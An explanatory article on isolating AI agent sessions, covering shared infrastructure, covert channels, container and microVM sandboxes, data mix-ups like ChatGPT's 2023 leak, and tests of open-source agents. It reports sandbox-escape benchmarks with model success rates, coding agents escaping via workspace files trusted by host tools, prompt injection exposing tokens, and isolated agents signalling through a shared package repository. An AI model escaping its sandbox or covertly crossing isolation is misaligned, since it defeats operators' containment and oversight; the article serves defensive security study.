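# Session Isolation of AI Agents and Leaks Through Shared Resources

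## What one running copy of a model has to itself and what it shares

Session isolation keeps people who use the same AI system at the same time from accessing each other's work. A company that offers a language model as a service usually runs many copies of it on a shared pool of machines, serving many people at once. Some copies work as agents, which means that software around the model carries out the commands it writes, such as running a program or querying a database, and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. Each copy should work only with the conversation, files and accounts of the person it serves. But the copies share processors, databases and tools, and information can pass from one copy to another through any of these.

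A model's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it turns one text into another. Answering a request doesn't change the weights, so many requests can use them at once without leaving a trace there. An instance is one running copy of the model working on one task, with its own context and tools. "Copy" is used loosely here, because two instances may share a single set of weights in one machine's memory. The context is the text the model receives for one request: instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents and tool results. Information about a user carries over to the next request only if the software puts it into the context again.

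A thread is the stored message history of one conversation, which the software finds by an identifier. A session is the period of one user's or one task's work with the agent, together with all the stored state that belongs to it, so it may include files and running programs as well as messages. A tenant is a customer or organisation whose data must stay separate from that of others on the same service. A hospital with 500 staff might be one tenant with 500 users and many thousands of sessions, and it may well want isolation among its own staff too.

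### The path of one request

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and several similar programs work as a short loop. When a message arrives, a gateway checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. The runtime, the program around the model, then retrieves the session's context and any relevant long-term memory. It builds a system prompt from these and from descriptions of the available tools, and starts a list with that prompt and the user's message. The model receives the whole list and produces an output, which the runtime appends. If the output calls a tool, the runtime runs the tool, appends the result and sends the longer list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. The runtime then shows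 the user only some of the messages in the list, but the rest can still contain sensitive data. In the paper's example, a user asks for next week's weather in a spreadsheet, and the runtime adds the user's location to the list from memory, although the user never typed it.

A hosted service runs the same loop but separates its parts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* divides an agent into a session, which is an append-only log of everything that happened; a harness, which is the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls; and a sandbox, where the model's code runs and its files are kept. The harness writes each event to the log as it goes. It holds nothing that must survive a crash, because a replacement can start with the session's identifier, fetch the log and resume from the last event. Harnesses are therefore interchangeable, and only an identifier ties a given harness to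 a given customer.

Anthropic at first ran all three parts in one container, a group of processes that have a restricted view of a machine and share its operating-system kernel with others. When a container failed, the session was lost. Engineers could not easily inspect a faulty container because it often held user data. The container also held the credentials alongside the code that the model wrote. Separating the parts addressed these problems and made the service faster, because a session that needs no sandbox no longer waits for one. The median time to the first word of a reply fell by roughly 60 percent. The drawback is that there are more interfaces, and at each one the software must attach the right identifier to the right request.

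The session log keeps text that the model's context loses, which matters for privacy. Long tasks outgrow the amount of text a model can take in, so the harness summarises or drops older material from the context, but it can fetch any stretch of that material again from the log. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the log records every model call, tool call and result, and an operator can reconstruct a whole run from it. Text that left the context long ago may therefore still be stored in a database beside other customers' text.

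### Two customers on the same path

Suppose an accounting firm and a clinic rent the same hosted agent. At the same time, an accountant asks it to total a folder of invoices and a receptionist asks it to draft next week's rota. The application turns each login into a tenant identifier and a session identifier. It queries the same database once with each pair of identifiers and builds a separate context from each history it gets back. It then sends both contexts to the same model server. The server may compute the two replies side by side with the same weights, and it may reuse stored work where two requests begin with the same text, a technique called prefix caching.

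The reply for the accountant contains a short program to add up the invoices, which the harness runs in the firm's sandbox, perhaps a small virtual machine. The reply for the receptionist contains a request for the staff calendar, which an outside company hosts. In Anthropic's design, such a request goes through a proxy, along with a token associated with the session. The proxy uses the token to fetch the clinic's calendar credentials from a vault and makes the call itself, so the credentials never enter the sandbox or the harness. Both results then go into the same log store under different identifiers.

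The firm and the clinic are separated only by the different text in their contexts, the different files in their sandboxes, and a series of look-ups by identifier. Nothing in the weights distinguishes them. The table shows a typical arrangement, and a provider can move many entries to the left by paying for more separate equipment.

| Layer | Private to one session | Partitioned by an identifier | Common to all sessions |
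|---|---|---|---|
| Application and harness | The message list for the current request | Tenant and session labels on each request | Program code and the machines that run it |
| Session log | Nothing | Messages, tool calls and results | Database software and disks |
| Long-term memory | Nothing | Notes about a user or tenant | The store and its search index |
| Model server | The context, while a reply is in progress | Cached intermediate results, if the operator divides them by tenant | Weights, processors and the queue of requests |
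| Sandbox | Files and running programs | The record of which sandbox serves which session | The physical host and, with containers, its kernel |
| Tools and credentials | Nothing | Credentials in the vault and accounts at outside services | The proxy and the tool servers |
| Package repository | Packages already downloaded | Private package collections, if any | The repository server and its public packages |

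Isolation fails differently in each of the three right-hand columns. An intruder has to break a boundary to reach anything private. Partitioned data can leak without a break-in, because one query with the wrong identifier returns the clinic's history to the accountant's agent, which has no independent way to tell that the text belongs elsewhere. A common resource can reveal information even if it holds no customer's text, because its speed or contents vary with everyone's use of it.

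Personal assistants that people install on their own computers often lack the middle column. Pirch and colleagues note that for several people to use one such agent, the runtime has to manage a separate session cache and tool workspace for each person.

### What can cross, and why it crosses

One session can read another's data, as when the accountant's agent receives the clinic's rota. It can also change another's behaviour, as when a note from the accountant's session ends up in the memory from which the clinic's agent takes its instructions. This can happen without the accountant seeing any of the clinic's data. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the standard tutorial on how one machine can serve many users safely. Its first part lists these two problems as unauthorised release and unauthorised modification of information, and adds a third,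 denial of use, as when one user crashes the system for everyone.

Communication between sessions doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. Two agents may signal each other through a resource not intended for communication while each reads and writes only what its permissions allow, so a log of refused requests would be empty.

Crossings between sessions often result from accidental programming errors. For example, a developer may leave the tenant identifier out of a query, or a connection may return to the shared pool with the last customer's data still in it. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that such mistakes tend to go unnoticed because people do not try improper access paths in normal use.

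A curious tenant with a paid account and a valid login sends requests to see what comes back or how long it takes. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication of a general-purpose shared system is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Stricter password checks do not keep such a user out.

An agent can also cross a boundary because someone has misled it. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, to make the model follow an outsider's instructions. In Anthropic's original single-container design, an injection only had to get the model to read its own environment to expose the access tokens there. An attacker could have used those tokens to open new sessions without the first one's restrictions. Identity checks give little protection here because the agent is acting with its own user's authority. Pirch and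 colleagues therefore treat the model as wholly untrusted and want the surrounding software to enforce its rules whatever the model writes.

Finally, an agent may use a shared resource on its own initiative to help with its task. In 2026, agents that OpenAI had isolated from one another communicated through a shared package repository. This can happen without an outsider's involvement, and a search for injected text would then find nothing.

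### Confinement and common mechanisms

Computer scientists worked out the general form of these problems half a century ago, when companies and universities first let many people use one machine. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. Access controls can stop the service from accessing anything else, but they cannot by themselves stop it from passing the customer's data to its owner. A leak generally leaves the customer with no evidence for a complaint, whereas bad results would provide some.

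Lampson lists ways a service can leak the data it is given. The service can store the data until its owner next calls it, write it to a file, or send it in a message. It can encode a few bits in the bill. If the system forbids reading and writing a file at the same time, the service can signal another program by opening and closing a file, because the other program can check whether the file is free or busy. It can also vary its load on the machine, which a second program can detect as a change in speed.

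A confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it cannot preserve information from one call to the next. A memoryless program that calls no other program is confined, but Lampson thought this rule of total isolation impractical, since even ordinary requests to the operating system count as calls. A more workable rule allows calls if every program called is either trusted or itself confined. For an agent, this condition covers every tool server, database and package repository it can reach. For subtler routes, such as the customer's bill and the load on the system, Lampson proposed that the caller determine what the confined program feeds into them and that the system enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk traffic. He conceded that this might take a lot of computing resources. Customers willing to accept some leakage could instead limit how much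 information such a route can carry.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism says that designers should minimise the machinery that more than one user shares and that all users depend on. Any shared mechanism can carry information between its users, and a mechanism that serves everybody has to satisfy the most demanding of them. They therefore advised putting a function in a library that each user can run separately, rather than inside the shared supervisor program. The principle is still a control in the security catalogue of NIST, the US standards institute, and myctrl.tools' *SA-8(2) Least Common Mechanism* reproduces it. For agents, it favours a separate sandbox for each session over one shared workspace. Applied fully, it would also favour separate weights and processors for each tenant, but few customers would pay for that, so in practice it helps identify which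 shared parts need the most scrutiny.

### Noninterference

Neither text gives a test that a system can pass or fail. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied one. They model a system as a machine that starts in a fixed state, changes state with each user's command and shows each user some output. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from all users, and let out(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* gets to see after it. Take two groups of users, *G* and *H*, and write *w*∖*G* for the same sequence with every command from *G* deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with *H* if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*,

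out(*w*, *u*) = out(*w*∖*G*, *u*).

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) states the condition more plainly, as a requirement that nothing the first party does can influence what the second party later sees. With the firm as *G* and the clinic as *H*, the receptionist's screen must look the same whether or not the accountant ever logged in. This protects the firm's secrets from the clinic and the clinic's agent from the firm's influence. Goguen and Meseguer call a group isolated only if the equation also holds in the other direction.

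The equation covers every possible sequence of commands, so the same test applies to all four causes, whether *G* leaks by accident or signals on purpose. There are infinitely many sequences, but Rushby sets out a theorem, a version of one by Goguen and Meseguer, that reduces the work to checking single steps. Call two states alike if the clinic cannot tell them apart. The equation holds if alike states give the clinic the same output, applying the same command to two alike states leaves them alike, and no command from the firm takes the system to a state that looks different to the clinic.

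The definition is awkward to apply to agents for two reasons. It assumes a deterministic machine, but language models commonly pick their words with some randomness, so a test would have to compare the probabilities of replies instead of single replies. It also assumes that everything a user learns comes through the output function. If that function records only text, a system can pass even though its response times reveal information about other customers. If it includes response times, almost any service with a shared queue fails, because one customer's long job delays the next customer's reply. Strict noninterference is therefore better understood as a standard for measuring leaks than as a description of any commercial service.

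### Storage and timing channels

Lampson called routes that were never intended to carry information "covert". Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, sorts them into two kinds. In a storage channel, one process directly or indirectly writes to a storage location and another directly or indirectly reads it. This can happen even when there is no file that both can open. Under the Unix operating system, for example, a user cannot remove a directory that still has something in it, so a user whose attempt is refused learns that another process has put files there, even if the user cannot see them. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of a resource, such as the processor, and the other observes the effect on its own response time.

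Gligor adds that storage and timing channels are not fundamentally different in theory, and that one can become the other depending on whether the receiver consults a stored value or a clock. In practice, a designer can often close a storage channel by changing the rules for an operation or dividing the storage, though this makes the system somewhat slower or less compatible. Timing channels that arise from common hardware are harder to remove. As long as a system shares processors, memory or the connections between them, some channel will exist whatever the system's specification. Giving each processor its own cache reduces contention but doesn't remove the channel. Other users' activity adds noise, but error-correcting codes can overcome it by lowering the transmission rate.

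A covert channel in this sense needs a sender and a receiver that cooperate, such as two agents that signal to each other. A curious tenant who times replies is instead using a side channel, which needs only an observer because the other party gives off the signal unknowingly. The same queue or cache can serve as either.

### Why isolation is narrower than containment

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary distinguishes complete isolation from confinement. Complete isolation separates users into compartments between which no information or control can flow. Confinement lets a borrowed program use data but ensures that it cannot release them. Session isolation aims for complete isolation. Containment, which means keeping everything an agent can affect within intended limits, includes confinement and much more.

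The accounting firm's agent could be perfectly isolated from the clinic and still email the firm's invoices to a stranger or delete the originals, without using a covert channel. Gligor similarly argues that in systems that let programs share their users' data at will, it is not meaningful to ask how a program might release information secretly, because it can do so openly. An agent with long-term memory also breaks Lampson's first condition, since such memory is meant to preserve information from one session to the next.

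Current writing on agents often uses "isolation" in a broader sense. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) organises the field around five boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and its environment. These boundaries mostly separate an agent from its surroundings or from agents it works with, so a service could separate its tenants well and still fail at several of them. Pirch and colleagues found such a gap in all four open-source agents they examined. Each agent put trusted and untrusted data into a single context, so one tool's output could influence how the agent used the next tool within one user's session.

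## Processes, containers and virtual machines around an agent

The sandbox that runs an agent's code may be an ordinary process, a container or a virtual machine, but the model usually runs elsewhere. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes cloud platforms where a microVM, a small virtual machine started quickly for one job, holds the harness, files and tools, while a separate service runs the model. Anthropic's design also moves the harness out of the sandbox. A sandbox therefore does not protect the caches or accelerator memory that customers share on the model server.

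### Processes and containers

An operating system's kernel controls programs' access to memory, files and devices. It gives each process, or running program, its own address space, which maps memory addresses to physical memory and normally excludes other processes' data. To use anything outside its own memory, such as a file or a network connection, a process has to send the kernel a request called a system call. The kernel normally gives processes under the same user account the same access. If the accounting firm's and the clinic's programs ran as separate processes under one account, each would have its own memory but could open the other's files.

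Features such as Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS can restrict a process further, for example to one folder. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classes the sandboxes built into coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex with those that rely on the operating system or a language runtime instead of a separate kernel. Such sandboxes are attractive because they are fast. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a design that uses only features available to an ordinary Linux user and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. It argues that containers and microVMs involve too much machinery for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds.

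A container combines several such restrictions. Namespaces give a group of processes its own list of files, processes and network connections. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time the group can use, so that one customer's runaway program doesn't leave too little for the others. System-call filters refuse some requests to the kernel. The host's kernel enforces all these restrictions and answers every request the filters let through, so a kernel failure can break the isolation. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug affecting one container affects all of them.

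A tight filter reduces the risk, but someone has to fit it to the program inside. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, argue that a configuration meant to suit most programs exposes most of the kernel. It is hard to fit a filter to an agent because nobody knows in advance what code the model will write. The software that starts containers is another weak point. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* notes that this software often runs as a privileged user with access to most of the host's system calls.

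### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process and imitates Linux. When a sandboxed program asks for its own process number, for instance, the Sentry looks it up in a table of its own, and the host's kernel never receives the request. Some requests do need the host, such as reading a file that the operator has made available. The Sentry then makes its own, different call, and a helper process called the Gofer opens files on its behalf.

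*The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that gVisor's Sentry offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls and needed only 55 host calls to implement them. Those 55 did not include calls to open files or create network sockets, two common routes of attack. A program that takes over the Sentry therefore controls a process with very few rights. To get out, it would normally also have to exploit the host's kernel, which shares no code with the Sentry. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* accordingly ranks an escape to the host as more serious than a flaw in the Sentry alone.

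gVisor protects the host from the sandbox and separates sandboxes from one another, but it doesn't separate two customers whose programs run inside the same sandbox. An attacker who takes over one of those programs has whatever access the operator gave the sandbox. For this reason, gVisor's developers recommend a separate sandbox for each customer. gVisor also relies on the host to limit memory and processor time.

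### MicroVMs

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, the guest kernel, and uses processor features to prevent that kernel from accessing the host's memory. Two components on the host maintain this isolation. The hypervisor, which on Linux is usually a part of the kernel called KVM, takes control when the guest attempts an operation it cannot perform by itself. The virtual machine monitor creates the machine and provides its virtual disk and network card. A program that exploits a flaw in its guest kernel gains control of only its own virtual machine, and must also get past the monitor or the hypervisor to reach the host.

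Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wrote the monitor Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for many customers on the same machines. Lambda had at first used conventional virtual machines, which were safe but too slow to start. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that the new monitor by then supported trillions of requests a month. Much of the gain over conventional virtual machines came from leaving out features. AWS lists Firecracker's original devices as a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (Amazon Science, 2020) says Firecracker has 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a widely used general-purpose monitor.

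Line counts are also used to argue that containers are unfit for customers who don't trust each other. Huici, in *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, estimates that a container's safety depends on about 40 million lines of code, essentially the whole Linux kernel, and a virtual machine's on about 250,000 lines of hypervisor code. Huici runs a company that sells microVMs, and the comparison favors them because it counts the kernel's entire source tree, much of which any one machine never loads, and leaves out the virtual machine monitor. gVisor's *Security Model* adds that code imitating a hardware device can be more complex than a simple system call, and that monitors often run without a sandbox of their own. Still, however the lines are counted, a virtual machine can make far fewer kinds of requests to the host than a container can.

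### Start-up time and memory

*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (2020) orders these designs by how much work they move out of the host's kernel. The table uses the same order.

| Boundary | Private to each sandbox | What has to fail | Start-up | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Address space and a list of permitted files | Host kernel | Under 10 ms (*Sandlock*'s goal) | No second kernel |
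| Container | View of files, processes and network | Host kernel or the software that starts containers | 1.014 s, including removal (Young and colleagues) | No second kernel |
| gVisor | Imitation kernel | Normally both the Sentry and the host kernel | 1.117 to 1.181 s, including removal (Young and colleagues) | 15 MB by design |
| Firecracker microVM | Guest kernel and virtual devices | Monitor or hypervisor | At most 125 ms | At most 5 MiB for the monitor, plus the guest's own memory |

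The start-up figures measure different things. Young and colleagues timed the creation and removal of containers through Docker, the most common container software, on a 2019 machine. gVisor took 10 to 16 percent longer than an ordinary container, and according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, Docker itself accounts for most of the time in such tests. Firecracker's specification counts only the time from the start command until the guest's first program starts, with a specially tuned kernel, two processors and 256 MiB of memory. Larger guests take longer. In jvns.ca's *Firecracker* (2021), a programmer started full Ubuntu systems in less than a second each, compared with about a minute for an ordinary cloud machine and at least 20 seconds with QEMU.

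gVisor's costs appear mainly while a program runs. Young and colleagues found simple system calls at least 2.2 times slower than in an ordinary container, and opening and closing a file held outside the sandbox 216 times slower. Pure calculation is unaffected, because the program uses the processor directly. For an agent even the slow operations may matter little. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which reports on agents in healthcare, measured 2 to 5 milliseconds of added delay for each new connection and 20 to 40 percent on sequential file reads. Each call to the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds.

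Memory is the larger overhead for microVMs. In an example from AWS (2020), a server with 384 GB of memory could hold about 3,000 of the smallest customer programs, which get 128 MB each. If each program's virtual machine monitor used its full 5 MiB, the monitors would take about 15 GB, or 4 percent of the server's memory. But a coding agent may hold far more than 128 MB for hours, and it is nearly idle while it waits for the model. Wu and colleagues had the harness report which memory the host could take back at each stage. On six test tasks with three agent programs, this reduced the harness's use of host memory by 34 to 45 percent and slowed the harness by 1 to 5 percent. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* advertises the same saving without a virtual machine, since gVisor returns idle memory to the host as a container does.

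Making sandboxes start faster can weaken their isolation. Much of the delay comes from loading the libraries and data that the agent's code needs, after the sandbox's isolation is set up. *Readie* (2026) avoids this by starting sandboxes from memory snapshots in which the libraries are already loaded. In tests on 15,000 scripts, start-up and total times were shorter. The paper warns that other shortcuts, which let different requests share live state in memory, can weaken the isolation between those requests. An operator might also reuse a sandbox for the next customer. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents in large container clusters, warns that a reused sandbox becomes a channel between sessions. It recommends giving each session a fresh sandbox from a pool started in advance.

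### How often containers hold

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can escape from containers with known weaknesses. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, built 18 tasks, each with a documented type of weakness. They told the model to escape and counted a success if it read a file placed outside the container. The whole test ran inside a virtual machine.

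GPT-5 succeeded in 50 percent of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 percent, GPT-5.2 in 27 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18 percent and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16 percent. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, later solved every task at least once in five attempts. It had crashed the sandbox in all 14 of its failed attempts. It could use 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, compared with 2.5 million for the earlier models, so skill doesn't explain the whole gain. But because it solved every task, the benchmark can no longer measure how much better later models are.

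Every container in the test had a security flaw, the models knew that escape was the goal, and nobody was watching for intruders, so these rates don't measure how often a well-kept container fails. The results do undermine the assumption that an agent will overlook a configuration mistake or an overdue patch. Marchand and colleagues excluded escapes from hypervisors, so their figures don't cover the microVM's boundary. Other measurements are scarce. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) groups only six papers under escape and adversarial benchmarks, and at least one of them instead measures whether models will write or run risky code.

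SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* (July 2026) reports a demonstration by researchers at Accomplish AI in which an agent escaped a virtual machine through a Linux kernel flaw that has since been fixed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance Marchand and colleagues cite, treats a hypervisor as the bare minimum and advises adding a container inside the virtual machine. An agent that breaks out of the container is then still inside the virtual machine.

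In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40 percent of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Most respondents came from the researcher's professional and university circles, so the figure is only a rough indication.

### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents on a developer's own computer, shows how much can remain shared behind a strong boundary. Each agent gets a microVM. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes what this separates:

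- Each sandbox has its own Linux kernel, and its processes are invisible to the host and to other sandboxes.
- Each has its own network, so sandboxes cannot contact one another directly, and outgoing connections pass through a proxy on the host.
- Each runs its own copy of Docker's engine. The agent can build and start containers without touching the developer's.
- The proxy adds the keys for AI services to outgoing requests, and the keys themselves stay out of the virtual machine unless the user puts them there.

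Inside, the agent can act as administrator. Docker relies on the hypervisor to contain it and doesn't count on restrictions within the machine. The same documentation also describes several connections to the host:

- The workspace, which is the project folder the agent works on, is by default the same folder that the developer uses, and the agent can change it.
- A store of skills, meaning reusable instructions for agents, is shared with the host for supported agents unless they have opted out.
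- Programs in the sandbox can write text to the host's clipboard, though they cannot read text already there.
- The developer's SSH agent, a program that proves the developer's identity to other machines, is reachable by default. Its private keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can ask it to log in or sign something.
- Some tool servers run on the host, outside the virtual machine. They use MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard by which agents call external tools. If such a server starts a container, it uses the host's own Docker engine.

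Several of these can also connect sandboxes to each other. Two agents that work on the same folder can read and alter each other's files, even though they have separate kernels and no network between them. The same might happen through a skills store that several sandboxes can write to. A sandbox can also carry material from one task to the next, because its private files survive restarts until the user deletes the sandbox.

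Users can choose how much of the workspace to share. Without a mounted folder, the agent works only on files inside the virtual machine. With a direct mount, the agent edits the developer's files in place, and Docker warns that its path-based rules don't protect a file outside the folder if that file has a second name inside it. Clone mode gives the agent a private copy of a code repository and read-only access to the original. The agent's edits reach the host when the developer fetches them. Docker recommends this mode when several agents work on one repository. Clone mode prevents unauthorised changes but not disclosure, since the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including password files.

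### Files that programs outside the boundary trust

A shared workspace can let an agent bypass its sandbox even if every component works as designed. Software projects contain files that specify how to build the project, which checks to run before saving a version and which helper program to start when the folder opens. If the agent is allowed to write to these files, an editor or version-control program outside the sandbox may read its changes and act on them with all of the developer's rights.

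*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), written for the company Pillar Security, reported in July that this had worked against four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The agents mostly got out without attacking the sandbox itself. Some of the seven findings had other causes, such as rules that approved a command by its name regardless of what it would do, or a privileged service on the host that the agent could contact. Vendors had fixed five of the seven. Google rated the two in Antigravity as less serious because it judged them difficult to exploit.

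Pillar sells a product that monitors for this kind of handover, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But the vendors' fixes confirm most of the findings, and Docker gives a similar warning about its own direct mounts. Docker advises developers to review files an agent has changed as they would a stranger's contribution, and notes that some files that run automatically don't appear in the usual list of changes. Replacing a container with a microVM would not help here, because the file crosses through access the user deliberately granted. Cohen and colleagues propose asking for approval when an agent creates a file that can start other programs, and applying the agent's restrictions to the helper programs that read such files.

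The program outside might also be another agent. Docker's list of files an agent can change in a directly mounted workspace includes settings for coding agents. If the accountant ran two sessions on the same folder, the first could leave settings that change what the second does, even if each ran in a new virtual machine.

### The processor

Sandboxes on one host still share its physical processors. A processor keeps recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, and one program's activity affects how quickly another's data arrives. This is a timing channel of the kind Gligor described, and it exists even if the software has no flaws. More serious leaks come from processors that work ahead on a guess. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces can remain in the cache. On some designs, a program has been able to use those traces to infer data it was not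 allowed to read. Spectre is the best-known family of these attacks.

gVisor warns that hardware side channels may be open to any code on a machine, whether it runs directly, in a sandbox or in a virtual machine. The Sentry intercepts system calls, and a program can make use of a cache without making any. Protection has to come from the host's kernel, the processor's firmware or the hardware itself. Kernels built with certain defences block some Spectre attacks for everything that runs above them, sandboxes included.

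Many processors let one core run two streams of instructions at once, and both streams use the core's innermost cache. gVisor's developers note that a normally working virtual machine does not stop a program inside it from using a flaw called L1 terminal fault to attack another virtual machine running in the core's other stream. A provider can avoid this by never placing two customers on one core at the same time, or by giving a customer a whole machine, though its processors then stand idle whenever that customer has no work for them.

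## Message histories and long-term memory

A sandbox with its own kernel can't prevent a leak if the application puts another customer's messages into the model's context. Message histories and long-term memories are usually in databases outside the sandbox, and ordinary application code selects which ones to include in each request.

### How an application finds a conversation

Suppose the clinic's receptionist has a draft rota and writes "move her to Thursday". The model has kept nothing from the earlier request, so the browser sends the message with the thread's identifier and a proof of login. The application uses these to fetch the stored messages, then gives the model the whole conversation so that it can work out who "her" is.

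A personal assistant that people reach through chat apps has no login page, so it has to infer the conversation from the message. According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, OpenClaw routes each message to a session based on where it came from, such as a direct message, a group chat or a scheduled job, and the gateway holds all session state. it-huset's *Session Management*, a third-party guide, describes the session identifier as a string that OpenClaw builds from the agent's name and, depending on the settings, the sender and the channel. The same values always produce the same string, so a returning sender gets the old conversation back, and two senders with the same string share a conversation.

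### Errors that mix histories

An application that looks up a record by its identifier alone will return it to anyone who supplies that identifier. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent-memory operations, documents such a flaw in the interface through which people review stored memories. Someone with a valid login for one agent could approve, reject, delete or merge another agent's memories by supplying their identifiers. The developers changed each query so that it succeeds only if the record and the agent match. Every failed match now returns the same error, which doesn't reveal which condition failed. But all reviewers still use one access token, so the interface cannot distinguish between them.

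A global variable can cause the same mix-up even if no one supplies a wrong thread identifier. Many web servers handle several requests in one process, and every request in that process can read and change the same global variables. Suppose a developer uses a global variable to store the identifier of the current conversation thread. The accountant's request sets it to the firm's thread and then waits several seconds for the model. Meanwhile, the receptionist's request sets it to the clinic's thread. When the accountant's reply arrives, the program reads the variable and saves the reply in the clinic's history. Tests with one user at a time would not reveal this error, and slow model replies make it more likely by giving requests more time to overlap. The developer can prevent it by passing the identifier along with each request.

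Private messages can leak even when the software works as designed, if the default setting is wrong for the people using it. OpenClaw by default puts all direct messages into one session, which suits a single owner who wants continuity. Its documentation warns that if several people can message the agent, one person's private messages would be visible to another. The owner can separate conversations by sender, or by sender and channel. The command-line set-up applies the sender-and-channel setting to local installations, so exposure depends partly on how the owner installed the program.

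### The ChatGPT exposure of March 2023

The best-documented mix-up of user data in an AI service came from a reused connection. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast in-memory database, to avoid querying the main database for every request. The servers used the open-source library redis-py to manage a shared pool of connections to Redis. To query Redis, a server took a connection from the pool, sent the query, read the response and returned the connection.

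If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the library left the reply in the connection. The next request to use that connection, perhaps for another user, then received the old reply. Usually this caused an error because the data were of the wrong type. Sometimes the type matched, and the server accepted the data as valid even if they belonged to another user.

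At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March 2023, a change to OpenAI's server caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some users saw titles from another person's chat history, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline. It later found that the same bug might have exposed payment-related information for 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. This included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. Some of this information could appear on the subscription management page, and some confirmation emails went to the wrong people. OpenAI believed the number of subscribers whose data someone else actually saw was extremely low.

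OpenAI and the library's maintainers fixed the bug. OpenAI also added a check that data from the cache belong to the user who requested them, searched its logs for misdirected messages and improved its logging. Of these measures, the ownership check matters most for other designs. Each request was for the right record but received the response to a different request, so a stricter look-up would not have helped. Tool servers can mix up their clients in a similar way.

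### Chats exposed in 2026

Exposures reported in 2026 had other causes. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's web version that researchers at Parameter Labs disclosed in October. When a logged-in user opened a shared conversation, it could run its author's code in that user's browser. The code could then read the user's private chats and act on the account. The researchers tested the flaw only on their own accounts, and OpenAI fixed it on 26 October, eight days after the report. A month earlier, Ofonagoro's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (2026) reported on another cross-account flaw.

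Also in October, the news site Cybernews found an open storage bucket belonging to 302.ai, a service that resells access to many companies' models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) counts 17.6 million files in the bucket, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, gives a slightly higher count. Nobody has confirmed malicious access. Correct thread identifiers would not have protected users, because a visitor could read the files without going through the application.

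A third kind of exposure came from a sharing feature that worked as intended. Novinky.cz's *Chatovali s AI robotem Claude a jejich konverzace byly veřejně dostupné* (2026) reported in July that search engines such as Google and Bing listed hundreds of Claude conversations. Users had chosen to share them but probably did not mean to make them public.

### User separation in four open-source agents

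Pirch and colleagues tested whether one user of an agent could access another user's data. They ran OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. Before each test, they reset the agent's virtual machine to a clean snapshot. The main tests used the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B and mostly default settings. In the simplest of these, one user told the agent a secret and a second user asked for it.

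| Test | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user obtains another user's secret | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| A user changes what another has stored | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
| A user lists the agent's other contacts | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
| An added skill overwrites the agent's memory | Succeeded | Not applicable | Succeeded | Succeeded |

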